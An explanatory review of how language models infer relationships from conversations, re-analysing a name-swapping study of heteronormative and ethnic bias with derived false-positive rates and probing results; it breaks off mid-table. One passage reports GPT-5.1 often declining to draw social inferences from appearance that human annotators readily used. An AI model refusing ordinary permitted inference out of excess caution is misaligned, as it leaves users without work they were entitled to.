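# Social stereotypes in how language models judge relationships between speakers

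## How a language model infers a relationship from a conversation

Relationship inference is the task of deciding from a conversation whether its speakers are spouses, friends, siblings, colleagues or something else. People often do this when they overhear strangers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes do it because a user asks, but more often they do it without saying so, as a step in answering a different question.

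In an invented exchange, one person writes, "You've got my grey jumper again." The other replies, "It looks better on me. In for dinner?" The first answers, "Late. Save me some, and send me your half of the gas bill. Love you." The two almost certainly share a home, but the evidence about their relationship is mixed. Siblings complain about borrowed clothes, but couples and flatmates borrow them too. Splitting a gas bill evenly fits friends in a shared flat better than a married couple with a joint account. "Love you" suggests a couple, but plenty of sisters end every message that way. A careful reader would conclude that they are probably a couple, though siblings or friends are almost as likely.

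Many readers will assume the speakers are a couple if the messages are between Emma and Daniel, but some of those readers will assume they are flatmates if the names are Mark and Daniel, even though the messages are otherwise the same. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) found that language models are also less likely to infer a romantic relationship from a film dialogue when only the names are changed, from a man's and a woman's to two of the same gender.

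### The task and its test collections

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces an answer one fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment based on all the text before it. A user can ask it to infer a relationship by writing a prompt that contains an instruction, the conversation and a list of permitted answers, without building a special relationship detector. A small program then extracts the chosen label from the reply. The wording of the prompt can change the result, so Sancheti and colleagues tried several versions and settled on the most accurate one before changing any names.

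*DDRel* (Jia, Huang and Zhu, 2020) represents a conversation C as a sequence of turns, ((S₁, u₁), (S₂, u₂), …, (Sₙ, uₙ)), where each uᵢ is an utterance and each Sᵢ records whether A or B spoke it. Given the conversation, the model scores every relationship label in a fixed set R and returns the label with the highest score (the argmax).

Under this definition, the model must give a single answer even when two labels have almost the same score, as they would in the jumper example. The input also includes the speaker marks. These are names in most transcripts, so a model may see gendered names such as "Emma" and "Daniel" at the start of every line even when no utterance contains a gendered word.

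DDRel is a collection of film dialogue that later experiments on bias reuse. Jia and colleagues cut scripts into scenes, kept stretches where two characters alternate for at least three turns, and dropped any pair with fewer than 20 turns in total. That left 6,300 conversations between 694 pairs of characters in 300 films. The test set has 610 conversations from 78 pairs. The 13 relationship labels are child and parent, child and other family elder, siblings, spouses, lovers, courtship, friends, neighbours, roommates, workplace superior and subordinate, colleagues, opponents, and professional contacts.

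The labels do not come from the conversations. One annotator spent 100 hours with plot summaries and gave a pair a label only where the relationship was clear, fairly stable and typical, which left more than half of the pairs without one. A second person labelled 100 of the pairs again and mostly agreed. The answer key is therefore a good guide to the film, but a given scene may not contain enough to recover it. Volunteers who saw one scene at a time got 38.5% of the labels right; volunteers who saw all of a pair's scenes got 63.5%. (BERT, the best model of the day, scored 39.4% on single scenes. That figure is history now.)

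Films are also an unrepresentative sample of human life. Lovers account for 29% of the conversations in DDRel, and BERT tended to predict "lovers" too often. In one example, two people talk across four scenes about recording an album. Human readers recognised a working relationship, but BERT labelled it intimate. Jia and colleagues suspect that informal phrases and words like "wonderful" caused the error. Sancheti and colleagues found that the test set has no romantic conversations between two characters of the same gender, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in bias.

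*PRIDE* (Tigunova, Mirza and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a purpose-built classifier, trained on 783 pairs of characters from 254 films. It has 12 directional labels, so "parent" and "child" are separate answers. In the paper's example, a social media thread, B mentions what "dad" has promised for the weekend. A replies, calling B "sweetheart", mentioning a birthday and reminding B about homework. "Sweetheart" alone would suit a couple, but the homework, the mention of "dad" and A's gently commanding tone indicate that B is A's child.

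Two of their design choices bear on stereotypes. They removed personal names from the scripts to keep the classifier from memorizing particular films, which also kept first names from influencing the result. They also supplied the age gap between the speakers, because children are usually much younger than their parents and employees are generally younger than their bosses. The assumption about parents is close to a biological fact, but the one about bosses is a belief about workplaces, and it doesn't fit a 28-year-old founder who employs a 50-year-old accountant. Leaving out the age gap barely changed the results.

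### Counting right and wrong answers

Work on romantic relationships usually reduces the 13 labels to two: romantic (lovers, spouses, courtship) and everything else. Each answer then falls into one of four groups, depending on the correct label and the model's label. The counts below are for Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, on 271 DDRel conversations between a man and a woman. Sancheti and colleagues replaced both names with the placeholders X and Y, so this is an anonymised baseline. The counts are calculated from the rates they published.

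| | Model answers "romantic" | Model answers something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair is romantic | 64 | 148 | 212 |
| Pair is not romantic | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Total | 74 | 197 | 271 |

Precision is the share of the model's "romantic" answers that are correct: 64 out of 74, or 86%. Recall is the share of truly romantic pairs that the model labels romantic, here 64 out of 212, or 30%; the term for this below is romantic recall. The false-positive rate is the share of truly non-romantic pairs that the model labels romantic, 10 out of 59, or 17%. Accuracy counts every correct answer of either kind: 113 out of 271, or 42%. Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 0.45 here. (PRIDE's F1, averaged over its 12 labels, was 0.33 on a sample of 60 pairs where people who read the whole conversation history reached 0.84.)

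Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. Because 212 of the 271 pairs are romantic, a program that always answered "romantic" would get 78% accuracy and 78% precision. The smaller Llama 2 7B had a precision of 80%, not far below the larger model's, and a recall of 69%, more than double the larger model's. But it also labelled 37 of the 59 non-romantic pairs romantic, a false-positive rate of 63%. A model can get high recall by labelling most pairs romantic, whether or not they are. To show that a model overlooks one kind of couple, a study therefore needs to report romantic recall for each kind, along with the false-positive rate.

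### Cues, stereotypes and kinds of error

A contextual cue is anything in the conversation that is evidence about the relationship, such as a form of address, a shared history or a topic like the gas bill. A stereotyped assumption is a conclusion about particular speakers that rests on a belief about their group or role, and that the model or person holds with more confidence than the evidence warrants. A correct answer can therefore still be a stereotyped one. For example, someone who is certain that Emma and Daniel are a couple may be right, even though the messages don't justify that certainty.

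Heteronormative bias is the stereotyped assumption that researchers have tested most directly. It means treating different-gender couples as the normal case, so that same-gender couples are overlooked or described as something else. Sancheti and colleagues use the term more broadly to include a preference for traditional gender roles and nuclear families, but their experiment measures only bias in the narrower sense.

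Social bias is present when a model's error rate depends on who the speakers are, for instance when romantic recall on identical conversations is lower for two men than for a man and a woman. A single wrong answer doesn't prove it. Labelling the jumper exchange "siblings" when the speakers are flatmates is an understandable error. BERT's leaning towards "lovers" is a consistent error, but it isn't tied to a particular social group, and a training set full of film romances is enough to explain it.

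Overall recall can hide poor recall for same-gender couples. In a test with 95 different-gender couples and five same-gender couples, a model that identified 76 of the different-gender couples and one of the same-gender couples would have a romantic recall of 77% overall, but only 20% for same-gender couples.

### Performance in 2025 and 2026

Two recent benchmarks, or standard test collections, use video, which adds faces, clothes and rooms to the words. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, which average about half a minute and cover 14 kinds of relationship. A range of models answered 5,455 multiple-choice questions with five options each, so guessing earns 20%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with subtitles had the best overall score in the main comparison, 62.4%. It correctly answered 85% of the questions about what is visible in the scene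 and about 55% of those about things that can't be seen directly, such as emotions, intentions and relationships. Of the ten question types, relationship inference was often the one on which models did worst.

The scores are low partly because Kong and colleagues threw out every machine-written question that three earlier models had all answered correctly. They also picked out 200 questions that models had failed most often. People scored 74.4% on these, compared with 45.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for GPT-5.1. Choosing questions that models had failed was bound to widen the gap, and not all 200 concern relationships.

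Models often mislabelled a boss and an employee as colleagues, and a coach and a player as teammates. They also tended to assume that people in a classroom were teacher and student, whatever they were doing, which is a stereotype about roles. GPT-5.1 had the opposite fault, frequently declining to infer anything social from appearance, which human annotators readily used. Uniforms and apparent ages are sometimes real evidence, so a model that avoids using them out of caution will get some easy cases wrong.

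In *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), models rate how each person regards the other on six five-point scales, including power, emotional involvement and permanence, instead of choosing a category label. Chance is again 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the reference ratings 56.9% of the time on 121 clips from an older research collection and 58.9% on 70 YouTube videos, compared with 47.7% and 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's lead is weak evidence that it judges relationships better, because GPT-5 wrote the first draft of the reference ratings and the human annotators changed only a quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated its score.

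They also replaced words that give the relationship away, such as "father", "boss" or "Your Honor", with blank markers. Working from the transcript alone, the open model Qwen3-VL 32B dropped from 31.4% to 29.0% accuracy on the first set of clips and from 37.8% to 33.6% on the second. Its accuracy was low even with the role words included, and the small drops show that these words explain only a small part of what it got right.

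*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figures for ordinary talk, based on transcripts of unscripted, face-to-face conversations. GPT-5 mini named the relationship correctly for 42.6% of the 441 pairs who knew each other. Answering "friends" every time would have scored 62%, since 273 of the pairs were friends. The model identified 13 of the 51 romantic couples (25.5%). It first had to decide whether the speakers knew each other at all, so it may have classified some of the couples it missed as strangers. The larger GPT-5.4 did slightly worse overall, at 41.4%, and much worse at its highest reasoning setting.

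People also struggled. On a sample of 50 of these conversations, individual annotators with only the transcript got 29.6% of the relationships right, and GPT-5 mini got 48.7%. Film dialogue seems to be far easier. *Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of around 75–80% on English scripts, though with a different set of labels. Screenwriters have to make relationships clear to an audience, whereas much of what real couples say to each other could also be said between friends. A model that does well on scripts may therefore have little evidence to use in real messages, where a name or a stereotype about couples can influence its answer most.

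### Where the inference arises in practice

Outside research, people rarely ask a model to choose a relationship from 13 labels. The model judges the relationship while doing another task, and nobody sees that judgement. Suppose one of five people in a group chat asks an assistant, "Book a table for me and my other half." The assistant has to work out which of the other four is the partner, or ask.

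Inferring relationships is harder in group chats than in two-person conversations, and there is little evidence on how well models do it. In *SocialNLI*, Deo, Sanders and Van Durme (2025) had models rate how plausible various social inferences were, using scenes from the television series *Friends* with about five speakers each. They chose scenes with sarcasm and irony, and did not ask the models to label relationships. The models' ratings correlated very weakly with human ratings, with GPT-4o achieving the highest correlation at 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement.

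A model also has to infer the relationship when it writes a message on someone's behalf. For *SI-Bench*, Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) took real two-person chats from a Chinese social networking app and had models write the user's next reply at an awkward moment. A reply that misjudges how close the two people are can end the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 5.94 out of 10 for its direct replies, against 6.40 for a human expert. *Your spouse needs professional help* (2023) describes a model that judges whether a message suits a given relationship. The sentence in the title, for example, might be acceptable between old friends but get an employee into trouble. On lines of film dialogue from the PRIDE collection, the model's judgements clearly separated close ties from relationships with a large social distance or difference in power.

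Other uses involve storing the result. Tigunova and colleagues had in mind a personal database that search engines and recommenders could consult, so that a parent who types "birthday present ideas for my daughter" gets suggestions based on the daughter's own posts. Jia and colleagues list chatbots and recommendation, as well as criminal investigation and the treatment of mental disorders, where a wrong label could do considerably more harm. Sancheti and colleagues describe an advertising system that offers cheap home loans to married couples, whom it identifies from their exchanges on social media. If the model mistakes two women who are married to each other for friends, they never see the offer and can't find out that it existed.

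## The presumption that a couple is a man and a woman

To learn whether a model makes that mistake because both speakers are women, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only the speakers' gender. The film-dialogue experiment by Sancheti and colleagues appears to be the only direct test of heteronormative bias in relationship inference. Its main finding is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to, because the models were so poor at recognising romance of any kind.

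### How the experiment worked

The DDRel test set has 610 conversations but no same-gender couples, so Sancheti and colleagues kept only the 327 conversations between a man and a woman. They removed 56 of these because a word such as "sir", "ma'am" or "father" revealed a speaker's gender and would have clashed with some of the new names, leaving 271. They kept pronouns, since "he" and "she" usually refer to somebody outside the conversation.

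DDRel's original scripts contain no same-gender couples, so a model can presume that two people of the same gender are never a couple without losing any accuracy. The researchers chose the prompt that gave the highest accuracy on those scripts, so they may have picked one that slightly encourages the presumption they were testing for.

For the new names, they used a dataset of race and first names together with US Social Security records. They looked for names with more than 200 bearers, over 80% of whom identify with one group (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). They sorted each group's names into ten bins by the share of bearers who were female at birth, and picked three at random from each bin. Among the White names, for example, Jack is 0.4% female, Harley 42%, Peyton 62% and Kristi 99.8%. This gave 30 names for each group except Hispanic, which had 23 because some of its bins had too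 few names.

Each conversation then appeared with every possible pair of names from the same group. The order of the names matters because Jack can replace the man and Kristi the woman, or the other way round, so 30 names gave 870 versions of each conversation per group (30 × 29).

The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. The prompt described the model as a keen reader of novels and a code generator. It also contained the conversation, the 13 DDRel labels, and an instruction to choose one label and explain the choice in a machine-readable format. A reply without a valid label counted as wrong. Describing the model as a novel reader may have nudged its answers towards the conventions of fiction, where a man and a woman who talk at length often become a couple.

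### How recall changed with the names

Llama 2 7B's recall for romantic relationships was highest when one name was typically male and the other typically female, lower for two women's names, and lowest for two men's. This order held for all four ethnic groups, although the gap between mixed-gender pairs and pairs of women was smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, possibly because the model picked up less information about gender from those names. Sancheti and colleagues report similar trends for the other two models.

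In the anonymised baseline, romantic recall was 68.9% for Llama 2 7B, 30.2% for Llama 2 13B and 20.3% for Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B's recall differed significantly from its baseline with several kinds of name pair. The conversations were otherwise identical, so the names must have caused the difference.

The comparison between pairings is fair because every pairing used the same conversations, so a scene that is hard to read lowers recall for all of them. Using many names also keeps the result from depending on one odd name. But making 870 versions of a conversation doesn't add new scenes, so the experiment can't show how the models would behave on very different material.

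Two women's names produced more romantic labels than two men's, so Sancheti and colleagues suspected that a woman's name alone might make the model more likely to predict romance. They tested this by naming one speaker and leaving the other as the placeholder X. Llama 2 7B's romantic recall was between 60.5% and 63.9% with a man's name and between 64.6% and 70.9% with a woman's, depending on the ethnic group and on which character got the name. Within each group, recall was two to eight percentage points higher with the woman's name. With gender-neutral names it was 60.9% to 65.4%, closer to the results for men's names.

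The difference was much smaller in the other models. For Llama 2 13B, it ranged from 0.3 points in favour of men's names to 3.9 points in favour of women's. For Mistral 7B, it was between 0.2 and 2.1 points in favour of women's names, and a single conversation accounts for about half a point. Sancheti and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to predict romance when one of the names is a woman's, but only the results for Llama 2 7B clearly support this.

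### Why two men had the lowest recall

Sancheti and colleagues offer two explanations for the hidden-name result. The first is that models associate women with romance in general, because fiction so often gives women only romantic roles. They point to the many films that fail the Bechdel test because no two women in them talk to each other about something other than a man. The second is that the presumption against two men is stronger than the one against two women, and that the model treats X as a kind of average over the people X could be.

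The hidden-name test can't decide between these. Suppose the model treats X as equally likely to be a man or a woman, and write r(MF), r(MM) and r(FF) for romantic recall with a man and a woman, two men, and two women. Then:

- recall with one man's name is ½ × [r(MF) + r(MM)]
- recall with one woman's name is ½ × [r(MF) + r(FF)]

The woman's name scores higher than the man's by ½ × [r(FF) − r(MM)]. In the main experiment, r(FF) was higher than r(MM), so the woman's name would score higher even if the model had no general association between women and romance.

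An association between women and romance cannot fully explain the results of the main experiment. If the only effect were that each woman's name made a romantic label more likely, pairs of women would have had the highest recall, but their recall was lower than that of pairs with a man and a woman. Llama 2 7B must therefore have been responding to the combination of names, as heteronormative bias predicts. It could also associate women with romance, which would help explain why pairs of men had the lowest recall.

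### The check with swapped genders

Screenwriters may write dialogue differently for men and women. When a woman's lines appear under a man's name, the conversation might sound odd, and a model might stop labeling the relationship romantic for that reason rather than because both speakers have men's names.

Sancheti and colleagues tested this by comparing versions that kept each character's gender with versions that swapped both, so that the man's lines carried a woman's name and the woman's lines a man's. Romantic recall was about the same in both. In a similar swap in the hidden-name test, moving the name to the character of the other gender changed average recall by at most 2.2 points in any of the three models.

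Swapping both characters' genders is a good check on whether recall falls because a character's style of speech doesn't match the gender of their name. The swap puts two characters' lines under names of the wrong gender, whereas turning a man and a woman into two men does this to only one. If the mismatch were lowering recall, the full swap should lower it more, but it hardly lowered it at all.

Some lines suggest romance partly because the speakers are of different genders. Suppose a character in an old film asks, "What will the neighbours think if you stay the night?" The line hints at an affair if the speakers are a man and a woman, whichever of them says it, but it may not if both are men. Swapping both speakers' genders still leaves a man and a woman, so the check can't detect how much of the fall in recall comes from lines like this.

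Sancheti and colleagues mention a related problem with the pronouns they left in. If one character asks another whether they love "him", the question implies something different about that person's sexual orientation depending on whether they have a man's or a woman's name. The researchers treat such cues as a minor concern because the swap made little difference. That is reasonable for cues about how men and women talk, but less so for cues about sexual orientation.

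### How well the models recognised romance

The precision of Llama 2 7B's romantic answers stayed between about 78% and 84% across the name pairings. Sancheti and colleagues conclude that the model's romantic predictions are precise for every pairing but more frequent when the genders differ.

High precision was easy to get on these conversations, though. Of the 610 conversations in the full test set, 254 (42%) are romantic. All the romantic ones are between a man and a woman, so keeping only man-woman pairs raised the share to 78%, or about 212 of the final 271. (The published label counts of 155 for lovers, 46 for spouses and 12 for courtship add up to 213, but 212 fits the published scores exactly.) A model that answered "romantic" at random would therefore have a precision of about 78%, and Llama 2 7B had 79.8% on the anonymised baseline.

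The false-positive rate is more informative here. Sancheti and colleagues don't report it, so the figures here are a new calculation from their precision and recall. The 63% given earlier for Llama 2 7B on the anonymised baseline comes from these steps:

- The model found 68.87% of the 212 romantic conversations, which is 146.
- Its precision was 79.78%, so those 146 were part of 146 ÷ 0.7978 = 183 romantic answers.
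- The other 37 romantic answers were wrong.
- There were 59 non-romantic conversations, so the false-positive rate was 37 ÷ 59 = 63%.

The same steps give the rates for the other two models.

| Model | Romantic recall | False-positive rate | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 146 of 212 (69%) | 37 of 59 (63%) | 6 points | −8 to 20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64 of 212 (30%) | 10 of 59 (17%) | 13 points | 2 to 25 |
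| Mistral 7B | 43 of 212 (20%) | 9 of 59 (15%) | 5 points | −6 to 16 |

With 213 romantic conversations in place of 212, the false-positive rates would be 64%, 17% and 16%.

Llama 2 7B gave the romantic label to non-romantic conversations at nearly as high a rate as to romantic ones. Of the conversations it labeled romantic, 80% were romantic, compared with 78% of the whole set.

For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with the models being unable to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. Llama 2 13B did somewhat better. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 271 conversations as independent. The whole DDRel test set comes from only 78 pairs of characters, and many of the conversations are scenes between the same two people.

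### A change in readiness to answer "romantic"

These rates change how the gender result should be interpreted. We can think of the model as adding a score for the words to a score for the names, and answering "romantic" when the total is high enough. In a model that distinguishes lovers' conversations from colleagues' well, the two produce very different totals, and changing the names matters only in borderline cases. In Llama 2 7B, the totals were nearly the same for both, so names that lower the total should reduce the "romantic" answers for lovers and colleagues alike.

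The published precision suggests that this is what happened. On these 271 conversations, the three rates have a fixed relationship:

false-positive rate = recall × (212 ÷ 59) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

At a precision of 80%, the false-positive rate is about nine tenths of the recall. As a hypothetical example, suppose recall fell from 70% with a man's and a woman's names to 50% with two men's names. If precision stayed at 80%, the false-positive rate would fall from 63% to 45%. The false-positive rate would hold steady only if precision dropped from near the top of its published range to near the bottom.

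Llama 2 7B could barely recognise love between a man and a woman or between two men. The names changed how likely the model was to answer "romantic", whether or not that was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that it could recognise love in the first case but not the second.

That is still a social bias in the sense that error rates differ. Two men who talk exactly as a man and a woman do are less likely to get the label, so a system that acts on it will leave them out more often. Couples made up of a man and a woman are more common, but whether that base rate makes it reasonable for a model to expect them more often is a separate question.

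If a man's and a woman's names make the model more likely to label a conversation romantic, it will also apply that label to men and women who are only friends or colleagues, an error that gets less attention. For example, a program that screens office email might label a man and a woman a couple because they are sharing a taxi to a conference hotel, but label two men who write the same messages colleagues. Sancheti and colleagues concentrated on recall because their hypothesis was about couples that the model misses. Even without names, Llama 2 7B labelled 63% of the non-romantic conversations romantic and missed 31% of the romantic ones.

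### The missing same-gender couples

All the romantic conversations in the experiment were written for a man and a woman. Those between "two men" use the same lines with two men's names attached. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a model recognises an actual same-gender couple, and Sancheti and colleagues acknowledge that partners of the same gender may talk to each other quite differently.

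Real recall could be higher or lower than the experiment suggests, because renaming the characters in a script for a man and a woman does not capture how a same-sex couple's conversation might differ. Two women might mention a wedding, an ex-girlfriend or the day one of them came out to her parents, and any of these could help a model more than a line about the neighbours. But a couple who have learned to be careful about who reads their messages may leave out the endearments that a model relies on.

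The experiment therefore supports the claim that when a same-gender couple talk as a man and a woman in a film would, Llama 2 7B is less likely to label them romantic. It can't show how large the disadvantage is for real couples.

Names also indicate gender only indirectly. The bins are based on the sex of American children at birth, and a person called Jack may not be a man. The neutral names leave a speaker's gender ambiguous, but they don't test how a model treats someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

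### Newer models

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B came out in 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the name-replacement experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest substitute is a study of abusive relationships, *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum on Reddit, each describing two people, one of whom has treated the other badly. They rewrote every post four times, once for each combination of a male or female writer with a male or female partner, changing pronouns, names, family words and gender tags. They then asked four models a list of questions about each version, including whether the relationship was romantic. The table gives the share of posts each model labelled romantic.

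| Model | Two women | Woman writing about a man | Man writing about a woman | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 89.7% | 90.8% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT (version unclear) | 88.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 | 73.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 79.3% |

Gender made almost no difference to how often Grok, Gemini or GPT gave the romantic label. Llama 4's rate varied by six points, or about 28 posts. It was highest for two men, the pairing with the lowest recall in Llama 2 7B, whereas heteronormative bias would favour a man and a woman. Prama and colleagues take the gap as a sign that gender affects even this basic judgement. No effect in their statistical model for this question was significant, but none directly tests the difference between two women and two men.

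Gemini's row may reflect a mistake in the data. Its figures for two women and for two men are identical to two decimal places on all ten questions in the study, including those about violence, cheating and money, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Even without that problem, the results are weak evidence that the presumption has gone. People who post on a relationship-advice forum tend to say who they are writing about, and when a post begins with "my boyfriend", a model can identify the relationship without presuming anything about couples. Llama 2 7B, by contrast, was given film scenes in which the word "boyfriend" might never come up. Prama and colleagues also had no answer key, so their figures show how often a model answered "romantic" but not how often it was right. Their collection includes 45 posts that were originally about two women or two men, while DDRel has no romantic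 conversations of that kind, but they don't give separate results for those posts.

However, all four models were less likely to identify partner violence in the same relationships when the person behaving badly was a woman. GPT identified violence in 16.2% of the posts when a woman described a man's behaviour, and in 12.2% when a man described a woman's. A model can therefore label a relationship the same way regardless of the speakers' gender and still stereotype how men and women behave as partners.

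Two studies of fiction written by language models hint at how current models treat couples. In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) had four recent models write 120 stories about couples, and none of the stories turned a same-gender couple into something less than a couple. But the prompts had stated who the couple were. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude almost always gave a nurse a partner of a different gender when the prompt left the choice open. A model that accepts a same-gender couple when a user describes one may still default to a man and a woman when it has to guess.

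The transcripts that Guan and colleagues used would be better for testing this. The researchers don't report results by gender, but their scores for GPT-5 mini can be used to calculate a false-positive rate in the same way. The model found 13 of the 51 romantic couples, and its F1 of 28.0% on that label implies about 42 romantic answers in all. The other answers, about 29, were wrong, out of 390 pairs who knew each other but were not couples. Recall was therefore 25.5%, and the false-positive rate was about 7%.

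GPT-5 mini was more than three times as likely to answer "romantic" for a couple as for other people who knew each other. The ratio was 1.1 for Llama 2 7B and 1.8 for Llama 2 13B. The labels and material differ, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model clearly gets some information about romance from what people say. It still misses most couples, so names could still influence many of its answers.

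More deliberation may not help with those misses. Guan and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-5 mini compete to give the best answer, with a fourth copy as judge. Accuracy on the relationship labels rose from 42.6% to 46.0%, mostly because the system recognised more of the friends. But it found 11 of the 51 couples, two fewer than the single model.

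## Race, ethnicity and what a first name tells a model

First names suggest ethnicity as well as gender. In a second experiment, Sancheti and colleagues found no clear sign of prejudice against interethnic couples. The model's recall for romantic relationships fell whenever one of the names was Asian. They suggest this was because the model couldn't distinguish Asian women's names from Asian men's, which is plausible, but some of their own figures are evidence against it.

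### How recall changed with ethnicity

The researchers chose 80 first names, ten for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. The list includes Huong and Tuan, Latoya and Tyrone, Marisol and Luis, and Mary and James. At least 90% of the people with each name share a gender. At least 90% also share an ethnic group, except for White names, where the threshold was 70% because people from other groups often adopt English names.

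Each version of a conversation paired one of 40 women's names with one of 40 men's, which gave 1,600 versions of every conversation. The characters kept their original genders, so the new names never clashed with words like "sir" or "father". The researchers could therefore use all 327 conversations between a man and a woman, including the 56 they had dropped from the gender experiment.

Llama 2 7B's recall for romantic relationships was lowest, at 68%, when both names were Asian. Recall was also significantly lower with one Asian name than with none. Among the Black, Hispanic and White names, recall was about the same whether the two names came from the same group or different groups. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B showed a similar drop for Asian names.

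Pairs of one Asian and one White name scored better than pairs of two Asian names. A strong prejudice against mixed couples should have the opposite effect, so this is fair evidence against such a prejudice, at least in how these models label film scenes.

The drop for Asian names is small. In the anonymised baseline, with X and Y in place of the names, Llama 2 7B's romantic recall was 71.31%. The published scores fit 179 out of 251 romantic conversations; the label counts suggest 254, but no whole number of correct answers out of 254 gives 71.31%. At 68%, the model would have found about 171, eight fewer. In the baseline it also labelled 43 of the 76 non-romantic conversations romantic (a false-positive rate of 57%), so it was again poor at telling the two kinds apart. Precision stayed between 80% and 82% for every pairing. As with gender, the names probably changed how readily the model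 answered "romantic" more than how well it recognised romance.

With 16 combinations of ethnic groups, one would come last even if the models treated them all alike. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, prove that chance alone makes the spread across six groups about 2.25 times as wide as the difference between two, and admit that an early draft of their paper mistook this for bias. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. The lower recall for Asian names in general, found in all three models, is stronger evidence.

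### Looking for gender inside the model

To explain the drop, Sancheti and colleagues looked at how the model represents names internally. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. The model adjusts each embedding based on the surrounding text, so "Huong" has a slightly different embedding in a quarrel than in a phone call. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings.

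Nobody decides what the individual numbers in an embedding stand for. To find out whether they contain information about gender, researchers use a method called probing, in which they train a second, much simpler program to predict gender from the numbers alone. If this program succeeds on names it hasn't seen before, the embeddings must contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

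The probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the name is a woman's. The researchers collected 209,800 embeddings of the 80 names from 30 dialogues, half of them romantic. For each ethnic group, they trained the probe on 70% of the names and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits.

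| Names | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of always guessing the majority gender |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Black | 96.4% | 54.2% |
| Hispanic | 80.5% | 54.2% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 54.2% |

For Asian names, the probe did no better than guessing. But each group has only 20 names, so the probe was trained on 14 and tested on six, and thousands of embeddings of the same six names don't help much. Accuracy for Asian names had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across the five splits, so a weak gender signal is possible, but the difference from White names is too large to dismiss.

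An older paper, *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023), supports the probe. It tested how first names changed the mistakes BERT made on questions about everyday social situations. Men's and women's names usually led to different patterns of mistakes, but the patterns were indistinguishable for Asian names that BERT handled as a single unit.

Finding information in an embedding doesn't show that the model uses it. The same kind of probe picked out White names from the rest with 94.2% accuracy and Hispanic names with 89.5%, compared with about 51% for guessing. Yet swapping White names for Hispanic ones barely changed romantic recall. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, examined this gap in four newer models. They measured how feminine each of 470 names was inside the model, then had the model guess people's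 jobs from short biographies with those names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal measure correlated at 0.61 with the bias in the guesses across 28 occupations. The measure missed the bias for some jobs, including nurse, and wrongly predicted bias for others, such as physician.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found a wider gap with Chilean surnames. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to have attended prestigious schools than people with common surnames. But it gave almost the same scores to applications that differed only in surname. Those applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, while a film scene often contains little evidence about the relationship, so a name could matter more there.

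### Does unreadable gender explain the drop?

Sancheti and colleagues argue that Llama 2 7B is most likely to answer "romantic" when one name is a man's and the other a woman's. If the model doesn't identify Tuan as a man's name and Huong as a woman's, it gives the romantic label less often. On this argument, the lower recall for Asian names would be a side effect of heteronormative bias, with no separate stereotype about Asian people.

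If the difficulty of inferring gender from Asian names were the whole explanation, two Asian names should give about the same recall as the anonymised baseline, whose placeholders X and Y don't reveal gender either. Recall was 68% with two Asian names and 71.3% with the placeholders, which leaves about three points, or roughly eight conversations, unexplained.

The explanation also makes a prediction about pairs with only one Asian name. As before, r(MF), r(MM) and r(FF) are romantic recall for a man and a woman, two men, and two women. Suppose the model treats every Asian name as equally likely to be a man's or a woman's. Then:

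- recall with two Asian names is ½ × r(MF) + ¼ × r(MM) + ¼ × r(FF)
- recall with one Asian name and another man's name is ½ × r(MF) + ½ × r(MM)
- recall with one Asian name and another woman's name is ½ × r(MF) + ½ × r(FF)

The first equals the average of the last two, so one Asian name should lower recall as much as two, but recall was lowest with two. Either something besides gender lowers recall for Asian names, or the model can partly infer gender from them, contrary to the probe's result.

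This calculation is only a rough guide, because a model may infer a speaker's gender from context when the name leaves it unclear. An and colleagues found that the word "nurse" made a name's embedding more feminine, and that ambiguous names shifted most. Similarly, a model might take Huong for a woman because the other speaker is a man and the scene is affectionate.

More direct evidence comes from the hidden-name test in the first experiment, where one speaker had a name and the other was called X. The table shows Llama 2 7B's romantic recall for each ethnic group, averaged over which speaker had the name.

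| Ethnic group | Man's name | Gender-neutral name | Woman's name | Woman's minus man's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
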